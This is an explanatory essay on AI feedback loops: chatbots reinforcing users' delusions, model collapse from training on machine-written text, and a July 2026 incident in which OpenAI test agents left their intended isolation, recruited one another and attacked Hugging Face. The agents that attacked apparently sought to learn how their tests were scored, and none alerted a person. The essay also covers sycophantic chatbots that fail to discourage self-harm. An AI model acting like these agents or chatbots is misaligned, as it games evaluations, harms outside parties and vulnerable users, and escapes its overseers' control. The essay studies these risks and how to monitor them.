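In the statistical model, delusional messages from the chatbot tend to come before delusional messages from the user, but this doesn't prove that the chatbot's messages cause the user's. The same pattern could appear if the user's illness were getting worse for other reasons, or if a long conversation stayed on one subject. Television and radio have also shaped what people's delusions are about without necessarily causing them. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment could settle the question, and that deliberately provoking delusions would be unethical. But a company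 could ethically test the opposite change by giving randomly chosen users a less agreeable version and comparing their outcomes with those of other users.

Researchers can experiment freely on the chatbot's side of the loop. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 real conversation histories from 18 people to various models. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases. Adding 350 earlier messages from the same history raised this to 41.1%. The user's latest message was the same in both conditions, so the longer history caused the difference.

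Nobody knows how often such spirals happen. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 cases, and that reports link severe cases to at least 14 deaths. The true number of spirals could be much larger, because most people who are affected probably never contact a support group. But with hundreds of millions of users, some will become psychotic by coincidence while using a chatbot. Most of Moore and colleagues' participants believed a chatbot had harmed them, so their logs can't be used to estimate how common the problem is among users in general. That would require companies to share data on heavy users, both those who were harmed and those who weren't.

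### The same 30 messages to 15 models

In late 2025, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent 15 models a fixed script of 30 messages, one for each day (*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, 2026). The imaginary user began with mildly strange experiences and gradually became psychotic, with the AI as part of his delusion. Four raters judged when each model first described his situation as a mental health problem, and when it did so consistently. The table shows seven of the models.

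| Model | First recognised the problem | Recognised it consistently from | Days it advised him to step back from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 5 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 10 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Day 21 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Day 21 | Day 22 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 25 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Never | Never | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | 0 |

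Recognising a crisis did not always lead to useful advice. GPT-5.1 Instant eventually described the problem consistently but kept presenting itself as the user's helper. The four models that never recognised the crisis offered more emotional support as the user's messages got worse, which could make a real user more attached to the chatbot. But Sterna and colleagues consider Claude Haiku 4.5's reaction on day 3 premature.

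The study tested each model in only one conversation, so small differences between them mean little. Because the script was fixed, the study also can't show whether a better reply would have calmed the user. But the differences between models are too large to dismiss, and *Lost in Delusion* (2026) also found large ones. In that study, some smaller open models failed to intervene when a user's distress was part of a delusion, though they would otherwise have intervened.

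### Which measurements could have given early notice

The testers' comments, which OpenAI had before launch, were the earliest known warning about the GPT-4o update. But they were vague, and if a company stopped every release because someone disliked its tone, it would release very little. Written reports would be more useful if the company kept them and checked how often similar complaints had preceded real problems.

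A more specific measurement is how often a chatbot endorses a false statement at different points in a conversation, such as the first, tenth and hundredth turns. If the rate rises with length, something in the conversation is making the model less likely to reject false statements. A test has to include long conversations to detect this. The median conversation in Moore and colleagues' logs had only 14 messages, so a random sample would be mostly short ones. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 16 scripted conversations that get worse over 12 turns. This is better than grading single replies, but the conversations are far shorter than the histories in *DelusionEval*.

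Some of this monitoring could be automatic. Sterna and colleagues measured how much closer in meaning each reply was to that day's message than to the user's messages from other days. A high score suggests that the chatbot is following the user's lead. They designed the measure to cross-check the human raters, and it would need testing on ordinary conversations before anyone used it as an alarm. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a system that scores each user message for delusional language and gives the score to the chatbot before it replies. If a higher score makes the chatbot more careful, the system adds a balancing loop to the conversation.

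Users often like sycophancy, so the problem did not show up in average approval. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, in which sycophantic answers made people less willing to repair a conflict but increased their trust in the AI and their preference for it. Ratings can therefore rise as the harm grows.

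An average also hides rare harm, even when the people affected do complain. Suppose an update raises the share of positive ratings from 80% to 82% for 999 users in every 1,000, and harms the remaining user so badly that all their ratings are negative. The overall share still rises, to 81.9%. Among 500 million weekly users, the update would harm 500,000 people.

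## Models trained on the output of earlier models

A chatbot's answers can return to training more directly through the web than through users' ratings. People publish machine-written text, and developers collect web text to train new models, which then learn partly from the output of older ones. Over several generations, rare words, facts and styles can disappear while errors build up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Early on, a model loses the unusual cases in the original data, known as the tails. Later, its output has little in common with the original data and usually varies much less.

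Several kinds of error contribute to the loop. A finite sample misses some rare cases, a model may be too simple for its data (for example, one bell curve fitted to data with two peaks), and the training method may favour some solutions over others. Shumailov and colleagues consider sampling error the main one, and it can cause collapse on its own.

### Refitting a bell curve

Start with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Draw n numbers from it and fit a new normal curve to them. Then draw n new numbers from the fitted curve, fit another, and keep going. The maximum-likelihood fit, the curve that makes the sample most probable, takes its variance from the average squared distance between the numbers and their own mean. This comes out slightly too small, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. The expected variance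 after k rounds is

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)ᵏ × original variance

With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% a round and halves in 69 rounds. The table shows what happens to moderately and extremely unusual numbers if the variance follows this average path and the mean stays at 0.

| Rounds | Expected variance | Numbers more than 1 original standard deviation from the mean | Numbers more than 3 away |
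|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 31.7% | 1 in 370 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 29.3% | 1 in 620 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 19.9% | 1 in 8,700 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 9.8% | 1 in 1.4 million |

After ten rounds, the count of moderately unusual numbers has fallen by less than 10%, and the count of extreme ones by about 40%. A bell curve drops so steeply at its edges that narrowing it slightly removes much of the far tail, so rare cases vanish first.

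Correcting the variance estimate doesn't prevent this. If each fit divides by n − 1 instead of n, the expected variance stays at 1, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because chance multiplies the variance by a slightly different factor each round, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. With n = 100, the variance in a typical run falls by about 1% a round, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average up. The maximum-likelihood fit, which divides by n, lowers the variance by another 1% a round, so in a typical run it falls by about 2% a round and halves in 34 rounds.

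The mean drifts too. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, plotted 25 runs with n = 100, and each narrowed around a different value. With the maximum-likelihood fit, the expected spread between the runs' means grows by exactly as much as the expected variance within each run falls. So the variety lost within each line of models could survive as differences between lines. It is unclear whether this happens with real models, because few studies have looked at the long-term effects of models learning from one another, as *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) points out.

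Suresh and colleagues also worked out how long words survive. Suppose a model only records how often each word occurs, then generates a new text of the same length. For a rare word that appears λ times in the original, the chance that it is still there after k rounds is approximately

1 − e^(−λ · gₖ), where g₁ = 1 and each later g is 1 − e^(−g) of the one before

| Times the word appears in the original | Chance of surviving 10 rounds | Chance of surviving 100 rounds |
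|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 86% |

A word that drops out can't return, just as a district in the policing urn gets no more patrols once its last ball is gone. But common words last a very long time, and the variance of a bell curve fitted to large samples shrinks slowly. With a million numbers per round, the expected variance would take about 693,000 rounds to halve. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting is slow when samples are large and the fit is close to the best possible, at least in models this simple.

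### From church towers to jackrabbits

In *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues published the first prominent result on real text. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. For every passage of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), the model then wrote the next 64. They trained the next generation of the model on this output, which was as large as the original dataset.

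The measure of performance was perplexity on real text. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. When later generations trained on none of the original articles, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

The samples look worse than the numbers. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the model trained on real text continued with architecture. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations lost variety found in real text and wrote more of the passages that the original model was likely to produce. They also introduced errors, writing some passages that the original model would almost never have produced.

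The experiment is good evidence that the process happens in language models, but a poor guide to how fast it happens in large ones. Even the first model was weak, and dated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. The later generations also kept much of what they learned, since a perplexity of 28 is far better than the 115 that OPT-125m scored before any training on these articles.

The way the model generated text also trimmed the tails of the distribution. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) note in *FORTIFAI* that such methods would over-represent common text even if the model had learned the data perfectly. Because the generated text contained many repeated phrases, Shumailov and colleagues also tested whether repetition was to blame. When they penalised it, the model chose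 less suitable words, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

### Replacing the old data or adding to it

In most of these set-ups, new machine-written data replaces the old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping everything and adding to it. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. Each generation then wrote a new dataset of the same size. With replacement, prediction error rose from one generation to the next. With accumulation, it stayed the same or fell. (TinyStories is itself the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the "real" data here was already machine-written.)

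A simple regression model, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues took from earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob and others, explains the difference. Suppose fitting one batch of data adds a random error e to the estimate. With replacement, each model inherits the previous estimate and adds a full new error:

estimateᵢ = estimateᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ

With accumulation, the i-th batch is only one part in i of the data, so its error has only that much influence:

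estimateᵢ = estimateᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ / i

When errors are independent, their expected squares add. If each round's data replaces the earlier data, the expected squared error after n rounds is therefore n times that of the first model. If the data accumulates instead, the error is multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², a factor that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Rounds | Replace, same amount of data | Replace, growing amount of data | Keep everything and add | Human data only, growing amount |
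|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 | 0.001 |

The "growing amount" column shows that having more data doesn't fully explain why accumulation works better. If each round discards the old data but generates a larger set, the error still grows without limit, though slowly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that their language models also still got worse in this setup, but less quickly.

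Accumulation worked less well for images. When variational autoencoders, an older kind of image generator, were trained on photographs of faces, error still rose slowly even though the data accumulated. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but lost details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention another group's study in which a different kind of model, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly despite accumulation.

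Keeping all the data also means that each round of training takes more compute. A compromise is to keep all the data but train each model on a random subset of fixed size. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues studied this approach, according to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Shi, Wu and colleagues write that this study and the work of Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that accumulating data can, under certain conditions, keep the error from growing without limit.

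### "Strong" collapse

According to Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, Dohmatob and colleagues claim in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, and that a larger model or dataset doesn't reliably prevent it.

A simple average shows how such a small share can matter. Suppose 99% of the heights in a dataset are correct and average 170 cm, while the other 1% come from a faulty model and average 180 cm. The overall average is 0.1 cm too high, and collecting more data in the same proportions won't reduce the error. This is a serious problem for developers who rely on more data to keep improving their models. But the example shows an error that stops shrinking rather than one that grows every round, and how much it matters depends on how wrong the synthetic data is.

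Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the definition of collapse. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit, so accumulation avoids it. But after ten rounds of accumulation, the error in the table is about 15 times what the same amount of human data would give, which is a failure by the stricter standard. Both results can be true, so a developer needs to know which one a headline refers to.

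Later proofs hold only under certain conditions. Zhang and Chen (2026) review the theory in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* and report that stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the sample size changes. They cite a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir that even accumulation prevents collapse only if the model meets regularity conditions, roughly that it responds smoothly enough to its data.

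Zhang and Chen's work shows how accumulation can fail. Before fitting a model, statisticians often discard variables that seem irrelevant. If a model has supplied some of the labels, they may discard a variable that matters, and no later model can use it. More data makes the ranking of variables more precise, but can't correct a ranking that the model's labels have reversed. In a test with 71 observations and 4,088 gene measurements, the selected variables moved further from the right ones as a model repeatedly relabelled the data.

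Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that collapse is inevitable without real data and generally considered irreversible. The first claim agrees with the proofs above. Collapse is irreversible for a model that can learn only from its own output, because that output cannot restore a lost word, but a developer who has kept the original data can train again on it.

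### How closely the experiments resemble real training

Critics, including Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues in 2025, object that many studies train models only on synthetic data, which no developer has reason to do. Training sets have also grown. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, presumably including both human and machine writing. This growth is closer to accumulation than to replacement.

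Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tried to meet these objections. Their dataset grew at every stage and included new human text each time, but the new human text's share of the data fell from 100% at the start to 50%, then 33%, and about 15% by the sixth stage. They could not reliably produce collapse in fewer than six stages. Even this design is harsher than ordinary practice, because at each stage the latest model rewrote all the earlier data, including the human text.

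The researchers also tested a way to weaken the loop. Models tend to assign very high probabilities to the tokens in text they generated, so the researchers changed the training to ignore any token whose probability under the model was already above a set threshold, such as 90%. They report that models could then be trained on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing.

Filtering can do more than slow the loss if it brings in information from outside the loop. A model can learn from a program that passes its tests or a proof that a checker accepts, even if a model wrote it. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which synthetic data improved models when a reliable check was available. But there is no test suite for a rare dialect or an obscure local fact, and a filter that selects for typical, fluent prose could remove the same unusual text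 that collapse removes.

The critics have the better case on general-purpose language models, because developers can keep their old human text, and experiments in which it is kept show slow decline or none. The risk is more plausible in areas with little human text, where a few years of machine writing could exceed everything people wrote before. The risk also seems to depend on the medium. Shi and colleagues accept that variance usually falls too slowly to matter in practice, but in their experiments the variety of generated images fell quickly.

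### How much online text is machine-written?

Nobody knows exactly how much machine-written material is in web data. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues cite a 2022 forecast from the research firm Gartner that most new training data could be machine-generated by 2030. They also cite an analysis that found synthetic images in LAION-5B, a large public collection used to train image generators, but this proves only that contamination exists.

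Any estimate from a detector depends heavily on the detector's errors. If a is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags and b is the share of machine texts that it misses, then

true share = (flagged share − a) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose a detector flags 30% of a collection and misses 20% of machine-written texts. If it wrongly flags 5% of human texts, the true share of machine-written texts is 33%, but if it wrongly flags 15%, the true share is only 23%. Repetitive human writing makes false flags more likely. When Myakala and colleagues set their alarm to go off for 5% of clean samples, it went off for 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples. Calibrating it on a separate clean sample lowered the rate to about 4%, though most of these test texts came from templates rather than real documents.

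Even a precise estimate of the share of machine text on the web would not give its share in a training set, because developers remove duplicates, filter pages and buy or license other text. The calculations above suggest that the share alone is a poor guide to the danger, which also depends on whether the machine text replaces human text or adds to it.

### Signs of lost variety

Rare cases disappear first, but they aren't necessarily the easiest sign to measure. In a sample of 10,000 numbers from the bell curve after ten rounds, the count of extreme values has fallen from about 27 to 16, a difference that chance could occasionally produce. The variance has fallen by only 10%, but chance would almost never cause such a drop in a sample that large. An indicator based on rare cases therefore needs either a very large sample or one deliberately chosen to include them, such as a fixed quiz on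 obscure facts. Xie and Hu report that performance on rare names and unusual cases deteriorates early. They also recommend watching for fewer distinct phrases and for lower entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the output is.

Variance can miss the problem in images. Shi and colleagues repeatedly trained an image generator on its own pictures, starting with up to 32,768 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Within several rounds, the generator was mostly copying its training images. The pictures had gathered into many tight clusters, but their overall spread stayed about the same. An entropy estimate based on the distance from each picture to its nearest neighbour fell steadily from round to round. It closely tracked the generator's ability to produce new images (a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of their originality score), while variance tracked it much less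 well. Developers can calculate the estimate from the training set before training the next model, which gives them about one round of warning.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, use a spectral measure, which looks at how much a model's replies vary in each of many directions. A separate program converts every reply into 384 numbers, so that replies with similar meanings get similar numbers. The measure then adds up the logarithms of the variation in each direction:

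log |G| = log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λₘ

where each λ is the amount of variation in one direction and m is the number of directions. Using logarithms makes the measure sensitive to small directions. If a model has variation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the smaller falls to 0.1, the total variation drops by only 8%, but the product of the two drops by 90%.

Gu and colleagues tested the measure for 50 generations on 1,000 short technical passages, asking the same questions each time. When every generation started again from the original model, the measure fell by 151, or about a third of the variation in an average direction. When each generation continued from the last one's weights, it fell by 1,537, or about 98% per direction. This second decline was slow until about generation 20 and then much faster, so the slow phase provided up to 20 generations' notice of the steep one.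 A more cautious version of the measure, which allows for the worst case among unsampled replies, missed the collapse. The main experiment didn't track accuracy, so the results don't show how long after the warning the answers became noticeably worse.

Factual errors can be harder to notice than repetition. Myakala and colleagues cite research on "knowledge collapse", in which models keep writing grammatical and confident text long after they start getting facts wrong. Perplexity can miss this because it mostly measures fluency. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues therefore wrote five questions for every paragraph of training text, each with a true and a false continuation, and counted how often the model gave the true one a higher probability. They used this test to compare training methods on a Llama model with about a billion parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles over six stages. They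 did not measure how much earlier it would detect errors than a fluency test.

Screening the data before training could give the earliest warning. Myakala and colleagues' score combines the variety of words, the frequency of rare phrases and how much a text's predictability varies across three small language models. In a test on 36 tiny collections of text, word variety alone ranked the collections by their share of artificial text slightly better than the full score did (correlations of 0.97 and 0.93). But the artificial text consisted of repetitive, hand-written templates, which are easy to spot, and the study did not test text from several generations of models.

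The screening test also could not show whether the suspicion scores predict harm, because the artificial text caused none. When 70% of the collection was artificial, a small model still learned at least seven of the eight invented facts hidden in the rest. Removing the three-quarters of the collection that scored as most suspicious also removed two or three of those facts.

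## AI agents that drew in other agents: the July 2026 incident

Model collapse gets worse only when developers train a new model, which they usually do months apart. AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps with software tools, may influence one another within minutes if they can exchange messages. When each agent that joins an activity brings in more than one other, the number of new participants grows with each round.

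In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing began sharing a message channel, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Within five days, about 1,200 agents had used the channel and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three researchers work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

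| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent posts the first message on the main channel |
| Three hours later | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| Six hours after the first message | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
| 10 and 11 July | OpenAI launches further batches of agents |
| 11 July, from about 06:00 | The share of agents taking part in the attack climbs quickly |
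| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large fraction of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents. The totals stand at about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files |

### Was the growth exponential?

The channel's growth looked exponential at first, but exponential growth has a constant doubling time, and the channel's doubling time lengthened. The channel went from one agent to 53 in three hours, which is 5.7 doublings, or one about every half hour. At that pace it would have had more than 2,800 participants after six hours, but it had 76. The doubling time over the second three hours was almost six hours. From then until the end of 13 July, the count doubled about once every 29 hours on average.

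At the six-hour mark, a linear forecast that added 23 agents every three hours would have given about 960 by the end of 13 July, 20% below the actual figure. A forecast that assumed 43% growth every three hours, the rate over the previous three hours, would have given 76 million. The linear forecast would have come close partly by luck, because OpenAI launched more agents in the meantime. The early counts also cover only agents that posted, while the final one may include some that only read.

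A smaller event left a more complete record. On the morning of 13 July, after a mix-up over names, an agent began signing its messages with a cryptographic key to prove it had written them. Wijk and colleagues list when each of 19 agents first posted such a key. In successive half-hours, starting with the first key, 6, 2, 6, 3 and 2 agents adopted the practice. At least one agent got the idea from another, but the number of new adopters didn't keep rising as it would in unchecked exponential growth. Activity had fallen by then, so there may have been few agents left to adopt it.

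Participation in the attack followed a different curve. On 11 July, after one agent reported a success, the share of agents on the channel taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. The higher figure is for the 533 agents that had been on the channel for at least four hours before the attack began. In a group of that size, the rise is from about 107 agents to at least 480. That is slightly more than two doublings, and a third would exceed the size of the group. Some agents may have taken part only briefly.

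Agents recruiting one another could produce that curve, but so could a single announcement. If every agent reads the same message and joins the next time it checks the channel, participation rises quickly and then levels off, even if no agent recruits another.

### Recruits, independent arrivals and new batches

The number of agents on the channel is similarly ambiguous. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, point out that agents could have converged on a shared channel because they had similar tasks or found it independently. The July record contains examples of independent discovery. The agent that started the main channel, for instance, didn't know that another channel had appeared about five hours earlier.

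Agents also invented the same things separately. On 9 July one agent set up a personal mailbox on the channel, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. The earliest clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found came roughly eight hours after that. A chart of mailboxes over time would show all of these agents as adopters, although only some learned the idea from others.

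New batches of agents also make recruitment harder to identify, because they add to the count from outside the feedback loop. Suppose 1,000 agents are running and each has a 5% chance per hour of finding a channel by itself. About 50 find it in the first hour and 28 in the twelfth, because fewer agents are left to find it. If the operator then launches another 1,000, about 77 find it in the next hour. The hourly count would jump even though no agent had recruited another.

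Separating this effect from recruitment in July would require knowing how many agents were running each hour. OpenAI withheld some of the numbers, and the published charts include only agents that used the channel at some point. The charts therefore can't show what share of each new batch found the channel, or whether later batches found it faster than earlier ones.

There is some direct evidence of recruitment. An AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and labelled their apparent motives, often more than one per agent. It labelled 25 agents as acting on an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. It labelled 97 as interested in how the test was scored, which many agents hoped to learn by attacking Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. If they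 are roughly right, most agents had their own reason to join, but they still learned of the opportunity through the channel.

The number of running agents limited how many could join the channel. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the 1,200 on the channel were at most about 6% of the total. The attack came much closer to running out of potential recruits, because nearly every established agent on the channel had joined it. Participation then collapsed when the runs ended. Two batches with different starting times stopped together on 12 July, so the agents probably hadn't simply used up their budgets, but the investigators don't know what stopped them. The eleven most important coordinators were all gone by early that day. Interest in the attack was also fading because it hadn't produced what the agents were trying to obtain.

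### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure how strongly a disease spreads by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people that one infected person infects. For agents, R is the average number of new participants that one participant draws in. It is the gain of the loop, counted in participants. (The same kind of ratio matters for AI research, where the question is how much further progress each advance makes possible.)

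For a group of similar agents, Wu and colleagues give the formula

R = d × q

where d is the number of agents that a participant reaches while it is active, and q is the chance that each of them joins.

Suppose each participant reaches eight others and each has a 20% chance of joining. R is 8 × 0.2, or 1.6. One participant leads to an average of 1.6 in the next generation, 2.56 in the one after and about 110 in the tenth. If the operator halves the time each agent runs, so that it reaches only four others, R falls to 0.8. The activity then dies out after involving an average of five agents, including the first. A warning that halves the chance of joining would have the same effect.

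A limited pool slows this growth. If 375 of 1,000 agents have already joined, then on average three of the eight agents that a participant reaches are already taking part. Only five can still join, and 20% of five is 1, so R is 1 and growth stops accelerating, although no agent has become more cautious. If the operator adds 1,000 new agents, the share that has joined drops to about 19%, and R rises to 1.3. New batches can therefore restart a loop that was running out of agents to recruit.

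In a large enough group, some agent will probably start the process even if each one is very unlikely to. If each of 20,000 agents independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting it, the chance that at least one does is 86%.

Nobody can calculate R for the July incident from the published data, which lack a full record of who drew in whom. The total number of participants isn't enough, because if one agent had started everything and each of the other 1,199 had joined because of exactly one participant, the average number of recruits per participant would be 1,199/1,200, or just under 1, whether the spread took an hour or a year. To measure the loop's initial strength, researchers would have to count only the recruits of early participants, since the last agents to join recruit nobody and lower the average.

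### The Morris worm

In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It spread much further than he intended. The internet then connected over 60,000 computers, according to Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991).

Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without drawing attention, so he tried to limit each computer to one copy. According to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States v. Morris* (1991), the worm queried each computer for an existing copy and usually moved on if the response was yes. Morris worried that programmers would set their computers to give a false yes, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. Computers were typically restarted every week or two, which removed the worm, and he expected this to keep extra copies from building up.

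This plan was fragile. On a network where every computer already has the worm, each copy produces one more for every seven checks it makes. The number of copies therefore stays under control only if each copy makes fewer than about seven checks between restarts. At one check an hour, each copy would produce about 34 new copies in ten days, and the total would double roughly every five hours. At one check a minute, the total would double roughly every five minutes. The one-in-seven rule slowed growth compared with copying every time, but it didn't bring the gain below 1.

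The court found that Morris had underestimated how often the worm would check whether a computer already had a copy. Security expert Steven Bellovin told Computerwoche that Morris "didn't do the arithmetic right on the exponential growth". Spafford writes in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that the worm eventually reached thousands of machines. The number of computers limited how far the worm could spread, but copies kept piling up on computers that already had it, until many crashed or stopped responding.

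Morris soon noticed that the worm was spreading too fast. He and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the worm had clogged the network, so the message arrived too late. Dealing with the damage cost between $200 and more than $53,000 at each site. His case shows that a loop can disable the means of stopping it, even when the person who started it recognises the mistake early.

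### Spread rates in experiments

Experimenters can record which agents influenced which others. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) traced harmful content as it passed from agent to agent. Infected agents typically infected others 10 time steps later, a delay mostly due to how often the schedule gave agents a turn. Some agents caught the content too late to pass it on, but even among those infected with roughly 20 steps left, 43% infected no one, while the top 20% caused 62% of the spread.

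An average R hides differences this large, and may have done so in July, when one coordinator sent an estimated 10% of all assignments on the channel during its active periods. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that traced back to that coordinator. If a few agents do most of the recruiting, stopping them can reduce R much more than stopping the same number at random.

R also depends on the model. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether ideas could spread through teams of six agents. One harmful idea spread among agents built on three of the models tested but not on three others. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and few ideas of either kind spread widely when they had to pass through an intermediate agent. A brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all spread.

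Wu and colleagues measured only one step, whether an agent continues unsafe work that another model has begun. Across four models, agents took harmful actions in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of cases when they took over unsafe work in progress. Agents that rarely start something harmful may therefore still readily continue it. If each affected agent then passed the work on, R would exceed 1 with more than 2.5 recipients per agent at the 40% rate, and with more than about 1.05 at the 95% rate. But these percentages can't be used as values of q for the July incident, because the study didn't test whether agents pass such work on, and taking over a half-finished task influences an agent much more than reading a message does.

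*Contagion Networks* (2026) reports a gain of 1.39 for three connected agents whose preferences influenced one another. A gain that high would mean runaway growth, but the estimate calls for caution. The measured influence between pairs of agents averaged 0.14 to 0.30, and each agent has only two neighbours, so their combined influence is at most about 0.6. The rest of the gain must come from something else, perhaps each agent's tendency to keep its earlier preference. The researchers also measured an average influence of 0.13 when they replaced the agents' judgements with coin flips, compared with 0.20 for real judgements.

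These calculations treat the chance of joining as fixed. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), agents' adoption of a belief followed an S-shaped curve as social influence increased, changing little at first and then rising sharply past a threshold. If joining works the same way, R can start below 1 and rise as more agents take part, so a small early outbreak may understate the risk. In the same study, a belief was harder to remove once established than to prevent, which makes early action more valuable.

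### Which counts could have given notice

The number of messages per hour would have been the simplest warning. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so any messages between them were abnormal. In the first three hours they posted about 400 an hour. An alarm at that point would have come about two days before participation in the attack began to climb.

But message counts don't measure recruitment, since they also rise when the operator launches more agents or when the same agents write more. A better measure is the share of newcomers who join an activity within, say, an hour of first seeing it, which doesn't rise just because there are more newcomers. If the share rises, something on the channel has become more persuasive or the new agents are easier to persuade. On 11 July this measure would have given staff a few hours' notice at best, because participation jumped soon after the first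 reported success. It would have been more useful as a sign that any new batch was likely to join too.

An earlier warning sign came on 4 July, when heavy activity by agents caused an outage at OpenAI. The company opened a security investigation the next day and paused some evaluations, then approved a restart on 7 July. The first message on the main channel appeared a day later. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May.

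It is less clear when people noticed the July activity itself. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, and OpenAI collected the channel's messages on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues don't report when anyone at OpenAI first saw the messages, because the company's own investigation was outside their remit. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that alerted anyone.

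### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues had records of most of the activity, but they had to reconstruct when each action happened. In tests, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but times near the beginning or end of a transcript could be wrong by hours. These larger errors matter for measuring spread because agents launched during the attack often joined soon after they started.

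The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and they sometimes took a while to catch its errors. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public information from their report. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

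People disagree about what the incident implies. One of the investigators has since argued that, compared with the cheating on tests seen six months earlier, it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. A more modest reading is that the agents tried too hard to complete their tasks and working together helped them. One researcher noted that their training had included some collaboration with other agents, which might explain why they accepted assignments so readily. Papadopoulos and colleagues, whose experiments did not involve these agents, call self-spreading ideas a real but currently limited risk.

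The participation data fit the modest reading better, because the spread relied on agents that OpenAI kept launching and collapsed when those agents stopped. But the loop did not necessarily end with the runs. The messages remained, and after 13 July a later group of agents found the channel and began signing messages in the same way.

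## AI systems that help build their successors

The agents in the July incident could draw in only agents that OpenAI had already launched, but AI systems that do AI research can also affect systems that don't exist yet. If a model helps its developers find a better training method, they can use that method to make the next model more capable, and that model may help them find further improvements sooner. Each round of this loop lasts until the successor starts to help with research, which usually takes months.

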